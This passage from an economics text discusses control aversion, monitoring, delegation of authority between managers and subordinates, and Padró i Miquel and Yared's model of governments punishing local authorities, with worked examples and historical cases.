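Since the result depends on the mix of agents, it may also depend on the society they grew up in. In *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) compared Germans from the former communist East, where the state watched and restricted people in most areas of life, with Germans from the West. In 2011 they recruited 721 working people, mostly university graduates, for an online version of the game.

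Agents chose an effort level from 1 to 10, and managers could require a minimum of 2 or 3 or set no minimum. Raising effort from level 1 to level 3 cost the agent only 3 units and gave the manager 28. Participants played ten rounds, each with a different partner. The averages below are for people who had always lived in the same part of the country, and "older" means born before 1980.

| Agents | Effort when free | Effort with a minimum of 2 | Effort with a minimum of 3 |
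|---|---|---|---|
| Older East Germans | 3.58 | 4.10 | 4.50 |
| Older West Germans | 3.86 | 3.86 | 3.79 |
| Younger East Germans | 3.33 | 3.49 | 3.63 |
| Younger West Germans | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.57 |

Among older East Germans, the minimum of 3 raised effort by almost a whole level. Among older West Germans, it produced no overall gain, because willing workers reduced their effort by about as much as the minimum raised the effort of reluctant ones. The two older groups did not differ significantly in how much effort they gave when there was no minimum. More of the West Germans lowered their effort in response to control, but they lowered it by no more than the East Germans who did the same.

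The younger groups, who essentially grew up in a reunified country, did not differ significantly from each other. Older people who had moved between East and West still reacted like those in the part they came from. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer conclude that living under a regime shapes how people react to control, but that parents pass little of this on to their children.

They also found that agents reacted less negatively when they expected more managers to impose a minimum. This fits the distrust explanation, since an agent can infer little about a manager's opinion of them from a restriction that nearly every manager imposes. A new manager who introduces checks that are standard elsewhere may therefore meet less resistance than one who invents new ones.

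The regional comparison is based on small groups, with only 47 older East Germans playing as agents at the start and 25 by the tenth round. The overall gap between East and West was significant only in the first five rounds, after which East Germans became more control-averse. The stakes were also low, since Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer paid only four winners an average of €376 each, or about €2 per participant. Given their earlier finding about flat fees, the low stakes may have exaggerated control aversion in both regions, though they do not obviously explain the difference between them.

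### Monitoring at work

Most evidence from outside the laboratory concerns monitoring rather than a minimum that agents cannot evade. Monitoring often increases effort, and Daniel Nagin and colleagues found in 2002 that workers' performance fell when their employer monitored them less. In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues found little sign of hidden costs in a field experiment with nearly 3,000 households.

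Monitoring can also shift effort from one part of a job to another. In an experiment by Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder (2016), monitoring improved performance on the monitored part of the job but worsened it on the unmonitored part. An employer who looks only at the monitored part will overestimate how well monitoring has worked.

An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, isolated the hidden costs by making control nearly useless. Its 693 workers extracted information from photographs of lacrosse matches for a flat $1 per batch of 20. After a first batch without checks, some were told they would lose the dollar for the next batch if they declared more than 8 of its 20 pictures unreadable. Shirkers could get round this rule by entering false information, so it drew almost no extra effort from reluctant workers, and e in the inequality was close to zero.

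Output fell by 5.5% on average. It fell by 8.7% among workers who had spent more time than most on the first batch, and did not fall among the rest. Output on the hardest third of the pictures fell by 20.5%, while output on the easiest third did not change significantly. If the difficult tasks are also the valuable ones, average output understates the employer's loss from such a rule. Tasks like these also don't measure the initiative that people lose when they fear being overruled, because the workers had nothing to propose.

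How an employer explains monitoring also affects output. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, divided workers in an online labour market into high and low performers, then randomly varied who was under digital surveillance and whether the employer cited the worker's earlier performance as the reason for its decision. Surveillance had no significant effect on average, but output fell when the employer did not give this reason.

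Good workers who hear such an explanation can see that the surveillance is not aimed at them, so they should take less offence. But output also fell when the employer removed surveillance without explaining why, which suggests that workers do not always reward trust. Perhaps an unexplained change in either direction makes the employer seem arbitrary, or perhaps workers took the removal as a sign that nobody cared about their output any more.

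Cai, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Money or Monitoring*, studied new employees at a Chinese car manufacturer, who could quit, unlike the agents in the laboratory game. They randomly varied the size of the signing bonus and the intensity of monitoring. Larger bonuses led to longer hours and fewer resignations, but no significant improvement in performance. Closer monitoring improved managers' ratings of performance, but more workers quit.

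The extra resignations are a cost of control that could not have shown up in Falk and Kosfeld's game. Monitoring made the job less attractive, and some workers had better alternatives, so their participation constraint no longer held. Whether monitoring was worthwhile for the firm depends on how much it costs to replace them. If replacing a trained worker loses the firm three months of output and monitoring raises output by 5%, each additional resignation cancels the gain from monitoring 60 workers for a month. Higher pay might persuade workers to stay under closer monitoring, but the firm then has to count the extra pay as part of the cost of control.

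## Managers who can overrule their staff

In many jobs the subordinate's main contribution is a proposal, and the manager's main power is to reject it and do something else. The manager has formal authority, the right to decide. But a manager who hasn't looked into the proposal will usually approve it, which leaves real authority with the subordinate. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyzes how this split affects the effort both of them make, and why a manager can lose by knowing too much.

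### Two people looking for projects

A manager and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some are so bad that neither person would pick a project at random. The manager's favourite project gives the manager a profit of B, and the subordinate's favourite gives the subordinate a private benefit of b, such as useful experience or an easier job. On average, the manager gets αB from the subordinate's favourite, and the subordinate gets βb from the manager's favourite. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the two people's interests agree.

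By searching, the manager learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. More search costs more. A manager who is informed picks their own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes *their* favourite and the manager approves it, since αB is better than nothing. The expected payoffs are therefore

manager: EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of E

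subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of e.

Each of them searches until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which gives the two first-order conditions:

(1 − αe)B = marginal cost of E

(1 − E)b = marginal cost of e.

Most of the results follow from the 1 − E in the second condition. The subordinate gains from searching only when the manager has found nothing, because otherwise the manager overrules the proposal.

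Suppose B is 100, b is 40, and α and β are both 0.75. Search costs the manager 70E² and the subordinate 25e². The conditions become 100(1 − 0.75e) = 140E and 40(1 − E) = 50e, which give E = 0.5 and e = 0.4. The manager therefore has a 50% chance of being informed and the subordinate a 40% chance, and the manager's payoff is 47.5.

If a better reporting system lowers the manager's cost of search to 60E², the manager ends up worse off. The manager's chance of being informed rises to 67%, but the subordinate's falls to 27%, and the manager's payoff drops to 46.7.

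In this setting, nobody knows the right action until someone has looked for it, and a manager who looks harder makes the subordinate's own search less useful. Pollution inspectors and tax authorities don't face this problem. As Aghion and Tirole point out, in models of monitoring both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, so closer checking makes agents behave better.

### The case for an overloaded manager

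If the manager becomes busier and search costs 130E² instead of 70E², the manager's chance of being informed falls to 20%, the subordinate's rises to 64%, and the manager's payoff rises from 47.5 to 53.2. This gain depends on the two largely wanting the same thing. When α is 0.25, the same increase in search cost lowers the manager's payoff from 37.8 to 27.8, because the manager doesn't want most of the extra proposals.

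A manager with free time gains by looking into a subordinate's project, so the subordinate has no reason to believe the manager's promise not to interfere. The promise becomes believable when the manager has too many people to supervise.

Suppose the manager supervises several people on separate projects, and the manager's search costs 10 times the square of its *total* across all the projects. With seven subordinates, the manager searches at 50% on each project and each subordinate at 40%, as in the first example. If each subordinate costs 40 to employ, the firm's profit is 52.5. An eighth subordinate who searched as little as the others would bring in 30 and cost 40, so profit would drop to 42.5. But with eight subordinates the manager has less time for each, so they all search more, and profit rises to 70.4.

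Aghion and Tirole call a firm *overloaded* when its last subordinate would lose it money if nobody's behaviour changed. In their model, a firm at its most profitable size is always overloaded. The firm in the example has no most profitable size, because each subordinate in a very large team brings in close to 60 and costs 40, so hiring another is always profitable. Only a cost above 60 would limit its size. The overload result also requires the manager to spread attention evenly. A manager could instead concentrate on a few subordinates, who would lose their initiative, and ignore the rest.

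Reputation and deadlines, like overload, can make non-interference credible. A patient manager who deals with a long series of subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only when a proposal would do real damage. A tight deadline limits how long a manager can investigate.

### Handing over the right to decide

The manager can go further and give up formal authority. The manager can then no longer overrule a proposal, so the subordinate's condition changes from (1 − E)b to (1 − βE)b, and the manager's from (1 − αe)B to (1 − e)B. In the first example, the subordinate's search rises from 40% to 65%, the manager's falls from 50% to 25%, and the manager's payoff rises from 47.5 to 53.1. If α and β are both 0.25 instead, the manager gets 37.8 by keeping formal authority and 21.1 by giving it up.

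Managers also delegate to make a job more attractive. Here Aghion and Tirole compare what each side gains from getting its own favourite instead of the other's, which is B(1 − α) for the manager and b(1 − β) for the subordinate. Employees may care a good deal about what they wear to work while the firm hardly cares, so the firm can save on wages by letting them choose. The comparison doesn't depend on how hard either side searches, because who decides matters only when both are informed.

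Formal authority can also keep the manager from getting information. Suppose the subordinate knows something from the start that would make the manager's search easier. Sharing it raises the chance of a decision worth βb to the subordinate but lowers the chance of getting b from their own proposal, so a subordinate without the right to decide shares it only if β is greater than e. In the example, the subordinate would share it when β is 0.75, but not when α and β are both 0.25, because e is then 27%.

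### Orders that staff can ignore

This section has so far assumed that subordinates carry out whatever the manager chooses. But a dean who wants classes taught through case studies cannot teach every class herself, and a professor who prefers theory can follow the instruction half-heartedly. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) argues that managers often delegate, even when they know better than their staff, because they couldn't enforce an order.

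In their basic model, a job lasts two periods and the only punishment is dismissal after the first. A worker who dislikes an order gains b by ignoring it but then has to find another job. A worker who obeys gives up b now, and gets it in the second period, when nobody can punish them any more. With δ as the discount factor, obeying is better if

cost of losing the job > b(1 − δ)/δ.

The manager must also be willing to carry out the threat. If the right choice is worth H, dismissal makes sense only if

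cost of replacing the worker < H × chance that the replacement agrees with the manager.

If b is 30, δ is 0.9, H is 50 and the chance of agreement is 60%, the worker fears dismissal if losing the job costs more than about 3.3, but the manager will dismiss only if a replacement costs less than 30. Someone who costs 35 to replace can therefore safely ignore orders, however much they need the job. Because the manager can't credibly threaten to dismiss them, people who are expensive to replace have more discretion, whether or not they have special knowledge. Marino and colleagues quote a remark attributed to George Shultz, a former cabinet secretary, company executive and dean, that in business you expect people to carry out your orders, in government you hope they will, and "in higher education, you give no orders".

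Bonuses can make the problem worse. Suppose the manager can pay a known objector 30 to comply in the second period and still make a profit of 20. A replacement would bring in 30 on average, so dismissal is now worthwhile only if it costs less than 10. A worker who costs 20 to replace would have obeyed without a bonus, but can now disobey without being dismissed. Marino and colleagues suggest this as one reason why some organisations avoid performance pay.

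Their model also gives a reason to keep teams small, whereas Aghion and Tirole make a case for overload. Each further dismissal harms the manager more than the last, so the manager will dismiss only up to a certain number of people. Suppose that limit is four, and an objector obeys if the risk of dismissal is above one in three. If ten objectors all disobey, each runs a 40% risk, so they would rather obey. With 15 objectors the risk is only 27%, so they can all keep refusing. The manager could prevent this by announcing in advance whom it would dismiss first, as with Kleiman and Kilmer's violators. A wide span of control therefore encourages initiative when staff propose things, but is dangerous when the manager needs them to follow orders they dislike.

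Evidence that workers who are harder to replace have more discretion comes from two rounds of a survey of American organisations. Managers and personnel officers rated how much choice their workers had over how to do their jobs, from 1 to 5, and how easy it was to hire people with the necessary skills, on a four-step scale. Each step towards "not at all easy" was associated with 0.11 points more choice among 310 companies in 1996–97, and 0.21 points more among 97 companies in 2002. Companies that had mostly given training useful to other employers, which makes leaving easier, scored 0.37 points higher for choice than those that gave none.

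These correlations are weak. Difficulty of hiring explains about 1% of the variation in the larger sample and 5% in the smaller one. People who are hard to replace also tend to be skilled, and a manager may leave decisions to them because they know more. Marino and colleagues partly address this by controlling for wages in the 2002 data, which strengthens the association. In the earlier data, which had no wage control, the association is only marginally significant after controlling for firm size and type of business. The survey is compatible with the theory but doesn't distinguish it well from the older view that authority goes to whoever has the information.

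### Do people delegate when it pays?

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a laboratory game. The projects were 35 face-down cards. One was the manager's favourite and one the subordinate's, and each paid that player 40 points and the other player 20 or 35, depending on the version of the game. The other 33 cards paid nothing. A separate, visible card paid both players 10. The manager first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give it to the subordinate. Each player then bought a chance of seeing all the cards, at a cost that rose from almost nothing to 25 points for certainty. People played ten rounds with changing partners.

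| Manager's points from subordinate's favourite | Subordinate's points from manager's favourite | Better choice in theory | Managers who delegated | Earnings when keeping authority | Earnings when delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

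Managers delegated more when it paid to, but far less often than the 100% the theory predicts. In the last version, those who delegated earned about 45% more than those who did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so Fehr and colleagues also asked managers how hard they expected their subordinates to search. Going by those expectations, 92% of the decisions to keep authority in that version cost the manager money. Practice helped somewhat, but in a 50-round session with a larger reward for delegating, managers still delegated in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

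One reason managers keep authority seems to be that they dislike being overruled. Managers who had delegated, found the cards and then been overruled by the subordinate were less likely to delegate in the next round than managers who had found nothing, though both had received the same project. In another version, whoever lacked the right to choose could neither search nor make a recommendation, so nobody could be overruled. Managers then delegated 67% of the time, against 41% in a comparable game with overruling. Fehr and colleagues think the motive is regret, since an overruled manager would have got the better card by keeping control. Regret can't be the only motive, because managers still kept authority a third of the time when there was nothing to regret.

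Authority also changed how hard people searched, by more than the theory predicts. Those with the right to choose generally searched more than was profitable. Subordinates often made no effort at all (in 28% to 54% of cases, depending on the version and the role), although a 5% chance of finding the cards cost only 0.06 points. Resentment of the manager doesn't explain the subordinates' low effort, because they searched just as much when a coin toss decided who had authority as when the manager decided. The effect therefore differs from the control aversion in Falk and Kosfeld's game.

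The most useful result for a manager choosing between overload and delegation is that subordinates responded only weakly to the manager's effort. In theory, a subordinate who expects the manager's search to be ten points lower should search six points more. The actual increase was 1.6 points. If the subordinate in the first example above responded that weakly, the manager whose search cost rose to 130E² would end up with about 42, not 53, and would have done better staying at 47.5. Fehr and colleagues did not pay people for accurate expectations, and careless answers would make the response look weaker than it was. But formally handing over the decision had a much larger effect than predicted, so people seem to respond much more to having the right to decide than to having a boss who is too busy to use it. In the version where both players got 35 from the other's favourite, the subordinate's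 search rose from 26.5% to 58.7%, when theory predicted a rise from 35% to 45%.

### When interference motivates

At Apple in the early 2000s, Steve Jobs talked to the head of design every day, rejected much of what the designers produced, and once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Apple's designers often said that this motivated them, although on Aghion and Tirole's account, being overruled so often should have discouraged them from making an effort.

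Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, get the opposite result by changing the manager's role. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager looks for an alternative to the subordinate's project. In Orzach and Quist's model, only the subordinate looks for ideas, and the manager investigates the idea the subordinate finds. If the investigation succeeds, both learn what the idea is worth to each of them. The manager's work can then save the subordinate from a failure, but it can also block an idea the subordinate wanted. Whether it motivates the subordinate depends on how often each happens and how much the subordinate cares about each.

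Suppose half of a designer's ideas are worth 10 to both the designer and the manager, 30% are flops worth −10 to both, and 20% are pet ideas worth 2 to the designer but −5 to the manager. If the manager approves everything, the average idea is worth 5 − 3 + 0.4 = 2.4 to the designer. If the manager can identify flops and pet ideas 80% of the time, rejects those, and approves everything else, the average rises to about 4.5, so the designer has more reason to come up with ideas. But if pet ideas are worth 20 to the designer, the manager's checks lower the average from 6 to 5.2, so the designer has less reason to come up with ideas.

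If the designer had the final say and could use the manager's findings, the manager would investigate less, because the designer would go ahead with any pet ideas the investigation turned up. If investigating takes effort equal to 2.5 times the square of the chance of success, a manager with the final say raises that chance to 80%, while one without it stops at 60%. With pet ideas worth 2, an idea is then worth 4.2 to a designer who has the final say, slightly less than when the manager has it.

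The reversal therefore requires that the manager's effort add to the subordinate's instead of replacing it, and that the two agree well enough about what to reject. Orzach and Quist argue that Jobs met both conditions, because he noticed flaws that the designers had missed and cared about beautiful products as much as they did. If he had been keen on cutting costs, he would have thrown out good designs along with the bad ones, and the designers would have called him a micromanager. The example illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. The account comes largely from Jobs's biographer, and designers who couldn't stand the 50 boxes may have left before they could be interviewed.

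They also show that a manager in their model delegates only when doing so makes the subordinate work harder. If real managers behave similarly, studies of firms that have delegated will tend to find that delegation motivates people, but we will learn little from them about its effects in firms whose managers are still heavily involved.

A manager's interference can motivate an employee even when the two are rivals. *Employee Initiative and Managerial Control* (Rantakari 2010) models a manager and an employee who both develop ideas, and the manager picks the one that is better for the firm. An employee whose manager has no ideas can get any pet project approved. A manager with a few decent ideas forces the employee to come up with something the firm would prefer, but one with many good ideas leaves the employee little chance of winning and so little reason to try. Aghion and Tirole's model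 lacks this motivating effect because once the manager has found their favourite project, the subordinate cannot offer anything better. Rantakari concludes that, as long as the employee is at least as good at producing ideas, the manager should keep the right to decide and either stay only slightly involved or do the work alone. The worst manager is involved enough to discourage the employee but has no strong ideas to replace theirs.

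## Governments that rule through local authorities

In Marino and colleagues' paper, the manager cannot control people who are expensive to replace, because they don't believe the threat of dismissal. Governments can have a similar problem with regions they would rather not run themselves. An empire may rely on a client king to stop raids across its border, or a modern state on a regional leader to stop terrorism, because local rulers can do the job better. If the ruler neglects it, the government can send troops, but that is costly for the government too. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared (2012) ask how much force a government in this position should use, how often and for how long.

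### A single period

In each period, the government first decides whether to intervene. If it stays out, the local authority chooses high or low effort, which the government cannot see. A disturbance then occurs, such as a riot or a raid. Large disturbances are less likely if the authority chooses high effort, but they can still happen. If the government intervenes, it takes over the job of preventing disturbances and chooses how much force to use. Some force directly helps, such as a curfew in the neighbourhoods most prone to riots. Anything beyond that, such as a curfew across the whole region, is *extra force*, which harms the local authority, burdens the government and does little to prevent disturbances.

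This simplified example uses invented numbers. It follows a version in Padró i Miquel and Yared's (2009) slides of the same title, in which a disturbance either happens or doesn't. A disturbance costs the government 100. Its probability is 10% if the authority works, 60% if it doesn't, and 40% if the government intervenes.

| What happens | Government's expected cost | Authority's cost |
|---|---|---|
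| The authority works | 10 | 10 |
| The authority does not work | 60 | 0 |
| The government intervenes without extra force | 40 | 17 |

If there is only one period, the authority has no reason to work. The government expects this and intervenes, since 40 is less than 60. It uses no extra force because that would only add to its costs. Padró i Miquel and Yared call this outcome *direct control*. Both sides would prefer the outcome in the first row, but neither can commit to the actions that would produce it.

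### Cooperation and punishment

When the two sides expect to deal with each other indefinitely, they can do better. In the best equilibrium, they eventually alternate between a cooperative phase and a punishment phase. In the cooperative phase, the authority works and the government stays out. In the full model, the government intervenes after any disturbance above a certain size, while in the example, where all disturbances are alike, it intervenes after some of them, chosen at random. During the punishment phase, the government uses a fixed amount of extra force, and each period there is some chance that cooperation resumes.

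The authority works if

cost of effort ≤ δ × increase in the risk of intervention from not working × authority's loss from an intervention.

The government uses extra force if

cost of extra force ≤ δ × chance that cooperation resumes × government's gain from cooperation.

The second condition is necessary because the government can always drop the extra force and settle for direct control. The extra force is worthwhile only because the authority will work again afterwards, for fear of another intervention. If the government failed to punish, the authority would stop working in every later cooperative phase, and the government would be left with direct control anyway.

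Suppose δ is 0.9, each unit of extra force costs the government 1 per period, and x units raise the authority's cost from 17 to 17 + 4√x per period. The best amount is 16 units, which raises the authority's cost to 33 per period. The government intervenes after 17.1% of disturbances, and each period of intervention has a 6.84% chance of being the last, so the average intervention lasts about 15 periods. An intervention costs the authority 130 in discounted terms, and the return of cooperation is worth 260 to the government.

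Not working raises the chance of a disturbance by 50 percentage points, so the authority's condition is 10 = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.171 × 130. The government's condition is 16 = 0.9 × 0.0684 × 260, and both hold exactly. When the two sides start out cooperating, the government's discounted average cost, including future interventions, is 14 a period, compared with 40 under direct control.

### Why the best policy still includes interventions

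The authority works throughout every cooperative phase, so every intervention punishes an authority that did its job. The government can infer this but has to intervene anyway, because an authority that expected forgiveness would stop working. In the example, cooperation lasts about 58 periods on average, and the region spends a fifth of its time under intervention although nobody ever shirks. If both sides were more patient, the government could forgive more disturbances, and interventions would become very rare as δ approached 1.

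This reasoning assumes that the two sides cannot agree to start afresh, although whenever an intervention is due, both would gain by skipping it and returning straight to cooperation. Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge in a footnote that their equilibrium would not hold if the two sides could renegotiate in this way, and that only permanent direct control would. The theory therefore fits best where the two sides understand the pattern of punishment well but can't easily negotiate an end to it. These conditions are hard to meet together, since governments and local rulers usually have ways to talk.

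### What the government would do if it could commit

A government that could commit to its threats in advance would make any intervention permanent. This larger threat would let it overlook small disturbances and punish only large ones, which are better evidence that the authority made no effort. Suppose, for example, that effort lowers the authority's payoff by 9. The chance of a moderate disturbance is 20% if the authority makes the effort and 40% if it doesn't, and the chance of a large one is 1% with effort and 10% without.

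Ignoring discounting, the government could motivate the authority with a punishment of 45 after each moderate disturbance, since 0.2 × 45 = 9. But an authority that worked would lose 9 a period on average. A punishment of 100 after large disturbances only would give the same incentive, since 0.09 × 100 = 9, but an authority that worked would lose only 1 a period on average. The government would also intervene far less often. Since a permanent intervention is the largest punishment available at any level of force, it allows the government to forgive the most disturbances.

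Committed governments also reward an authority for enough quiet periods by letting it stop working for good. The region ends up with either endless intervention, which would cost the government 56 a period in the first example, or endless neglect, which would cost it 60. The government could cut its cost to 40 at any time by switching to direct control, so nobody would believe either promise from a government that could not bind itself.

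### Harsher means shorter

A government that cannot commit can increase the extra force it uses only if cooperation is likely to resume sooner. The table applies the two conditions to different amounts of force.

| Extra force per period | Authority's cost per period | Average length of intervention | Disturbances that trigger intervention | Authority's total loss from intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
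| 0 | 17 | Permanent | 44% | 50 |
| 4 | 25 | 57 periods | 20% | 112 |
| 16 | 33 | 15 periods | 17% | 130 |
| 36 | 41 | 6 periods | 18% | 121 |
| 100 | 57 | 2 periods | 25% | 88 |

Up to 16 units, more force makes the whole punishment worse for the authority, so the government can intervene less often. Beyond that, each extra unit adds less harm, while the intervention keeps getting shorter. A government that uses 100 units is therefore more brutal than one that uses 16, but its threat is weaker and it has to intervene more often. This result depends on diminishing returns to force. If even the first units of extra force did little harm for their cost, the government would use none, and its first intervention would turn into permanent direct control.

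Padró i Miquel and Yared then ask how the best policy responds to changes in circumstances. In the example, it responds as follows.

| Change | Extra force | Disturbances that trigger intervention | Average length in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 17% | 14.6 |
| Effort costs 11 instead of 10 | 17.5 | 20% | 13.1 |
| A unit of force costs 2 instead of 1 | 6.25 | 22% | 18.0 |
| A disturbance costs 150 instead of 100 | 26.9 | 14% | 13.3 |

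When effort is harder for the local authority, perhaps because the local ruler has lost legitimacy, the authority gains less from returning to cooperation. Shortening an intervention then weakens the punishment less, so the government makes interventions shorter and harsher. It also intervenes more often, because the authority is harder to motivate. When disturbances do more harm to the government, time spent on intervention also hurts it more, so it again prefers short, harsh interventions, but the stronger threat lets it intervene less often.

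Cheaper force also makes interventions harsher and less frequent. In the published model, cheaper force and more damaging disturbances could each make interventions longer or shorter. In the 2009 slides, both make them shorter, but only under a particular formula for the harm that force does.

If international condemnation raises the cost of force, the government uses less force but intervenes more often. In the example, doubling the cost raises the share of time under intervention from 20% to 29%. According to the slides, foreign critics could do more by making concessions more attractive to the government.

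### Payments, concessions and replacement

Governments can also pay local rulers, provided the rulers believe the payments will come. Padró i Miquel and Yared find that the outcome can then depend on luck. If disturbances are rare early on, the two sides may settle into a relationship that relies on payments alone. After too many disturbances, the payments stop and the two sides end up in the same cycle of intervention as before. Interventions happen because there is a limit to what the government can take from the authority. If it could collect fines of any size, it would never need to intervene, because a fine punishes the authority and also brings in money.

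A permanent concession, such as independence or land, works much like payments. If the government would rather concede at once than keep relying on the authority, it does so and never intervenes. If it ranks conceding below relying on the authority but above direct control, the concession serves as a reward for long periods of calm. The concession also gives the government a better fallback, which makes a long and costly intervention harder to sustain, so interventions become shorter but more likely.

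The government may also be able to replace the local ruler. In the model, it relies on replacement alone if the cost is low enough and on intervention alone otherwise, because any new ruler would be identical to the old one.

### Rome, the Palestinian territories and Chechnya

Padró i Miquel and Yared illustrate the model with three historical episodes. One is early imperial Rome, which usually had fewer than 30 legions for borders thousands of miles long and so left much of the work to client kings and tribes. King Herod kept order in Judea without any Roman troops, while the same area later needed up to three legions. Across the Rhine, the Romans punished tribes for raids and then withdrew. After Arminius, a Germanic noble with Roman citizenship, destroyed three legions in AD 9, Rome waged a brutal campaign in AD 14–16 before Emperor Tiberius ended it and returned to diplomacy. More raids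 and punitive expeditions followed in AD 21, 42 and 50, but Rome still relied on local rulers and even made Arminius's nephew king of the Cherusci, the tribe Arminius had led.

Rome is the best illustration of temporary, repeated punishment. But Arminius went beyond neglecting his duties and attacked, which the local authority in the model cannot do. The model also leaves out joint revolts by several subordinates, which could have overstretched an army that relied on the same legion to threaten many of them.

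The second episode begins with the Oslo Accords of 1993, which required the Palestinian Authority to prevent attacks on Israel from areas that Israeli forces left. The episode illustrates hidden effort. After suicide bombings in 1996, the Palestinian Authority arrested 1,200 suspected Islamists and raided some 30 Hamas institutions, but newspapers reported rumours that its police quietly released such prisoners within weeks. Israel at first froze or resumed the peace process in response to events. It used increasing force after 1996 and restored military control over the whole West Bank in 2002.

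Padró i Miquel and Yared suggest three reasons for the increase. Attacks became more damaging to Israel as suicide bombings spread. Preventing them became politically harder for the Palestinian Authority as it lost popularity and as Palestinian support for the peace process fell, from 77.9% in December 1995 to 44.1% four years later. Foreign opinion also became more tolerant of force against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

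The model predicts harsher interventions after any of the three changes, so we can't tell from the increase which of them mattered. Interventions should become more likely if effort became harder, but less likely under either of the other two changes. Padró i Miquel and Yared don't try to separate the three. They also caution that their model compares settled situations and doesn't describe the transition between them, and that they cannot claim Israel's policy was optimal.

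Russia fought a war in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996, then withdrew and left Aslan Maskhadov in charge. It pressed Maskhadov to confront Islamist militants, and he did, at times by force. In August 1999 militants from Chechnya invaded neighbouring Dagestan, while terrorists attacked Moscow and other cities. Vladimir Putin demanded that Maskhadov arrest those responsible for the invasion or face further attacks. A second war followed, after which Russia governed through Akhmad Kadyrov and later his son Ramzan.

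The ultimatum fits the model well because it held a local ruler responsible for what others did from his territory. Kadyrov's installation fits less well. Russia combined force with replacement because it thought one ruler would serve it better than another, whereas the rulers in the model are identical. The withdrawal in 1996 may also have been due more to Russian losses than to any plan to restore cooperation.

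Padró i Miquel and Yared use these episodes to illustrate the model's main features. The episodes cannot test the model, because the two chose cases that resembled it and nobody can observe how hard the local rulers tried. Revenge, domestic politics and military exhaustion could all produce the same sequence of attack, reprisal and withdrawal. A test would need data on many such relationships, including the burdens on both sides. Researchers could then check, for example, whether governments intervene less often when using force is less burdensome.

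### Other evidence on proxies and force

*Proxy Wars* (Berman and Lake, 2019) collects nine case studies of indirect control, including Denmark under German occupation, El Salvador and Yemen. Berman (2021, *Book Talk*) reports that in six of them, governments that noticed their local partners cheating tightened incentives and monitoring and then got compliance. He adds that governments tend to start out too trusting and give aid without conditions. The cases are broader evidence that incentives matter, but they aren't an independent check on the model, because Padró i Miquel and Yared helped write the book's introduction. They also provide little evidence on whether harsher interventions are shorter.

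Chechnya provides unusually direct evidence on the effects of force. Russian artillery fired on populated areas at random intervals, without evidence of enemy movement, a practice called harassment and interdiction. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) compared similar villages that were and were not shelled between 2000 and 2005, and found that insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Siroky and Dzutsati note, however, that most scholars consider selective violence more effective than indiscriminate violence.

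The comparison depends on the claim that the shelling was close to random, which Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) disputes. Even if Lyall is right, the result does not confirm the model, in which extra force works by motivating a local authority. Shelling might instead reduce attacks in a village because militants leave, and they could then attack elsewhere.

Other critics object to studies that treat local partners as employees. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Local Partners Are Not Proxies* argues that these studies play down the partners' own aims and overstate the power that money gives their patrons. In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, the local authority can choose only how hard to work. It can't bargain over the task, find another patron or take up arms.

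Heavy dependence on the government may also make the authority worse at its job. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Understanding Proxy Warfare* reports David Lake's argument that the more a client depends on its patron, the less able and willing it is to make the political deals that satisfy local people. The 2009 slides include a version in which force above a certain level makes effort permanently harder for the authority. Later interventions are then shorter but more likely. The government can still gain by letting this happen, because the prospect of harder effort adds to the original threat and so prolongs the first period of cooperation.

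### When commitment or foresight differs

Both sides in the model know each other's costs. In practice, a local ruler may not know how much a government is willing to spend on force. Padró i Miquel and Yared suspect that a government with high costs would then use extra force to look tougher than it is, but they leave the question open.

*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a related problem in a single contract. In one example, a borrower offers investors an interest rate but can later refuse to repay. If that happens, a court seizes the borrower's assets and gives them to the investors. A borrower with assets of 0.75 can credibly offer a rate of 50% and gets a payoff of 0.25, while one with assets of 0.24 can credibly offer only 20% and gets 0.16. If investors can't tell which borrower they face, both borrowers end up with a rate of 20% and a payoff of 0.16.

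A high rate at which only richer borrowers would repay cannot last, because a richer borrower would gain by offering a slightly lower one. Only someone who meant to repay would want that trade, and investors would understand this. That leaves a rate at which even the poorest borrower would repay.

Applied to governments, Li's result suggests that a government gains nothing from secret resolve and has to prove publicly that it is not the weakest type. But the result depends on a standard restriction on what the other side may infer from an unexpected offer. Li also notes that earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion for repeated relationships, where the value of continuing the relationship makes promises credible.

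*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) deals more generally with managers who offer new terms each period and cannot commit to future ones. The agent has a lasting secret, such as a high cost of effort, so its actions today affect the terms it is offered later. Padró i Miquel and Yared leave out such secrets. They expect that including them would make the intensity and length of interventions vary over time and give governments a reason to replace rulers who turn out to be unsuitable.

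They also assume that both sides are equally patient, although an elected government may look only a few years ahead while a local ruler plans for decades. In examples that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reviews, an agent with more foresight than the manager breaks the plan early to change what the manager later asks for, and both can end up better off. But a little foresight can be worse than none, because an agent who looks one period ahead may see the gain from a violation but not the punishment that follows.

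### Efficient for whom

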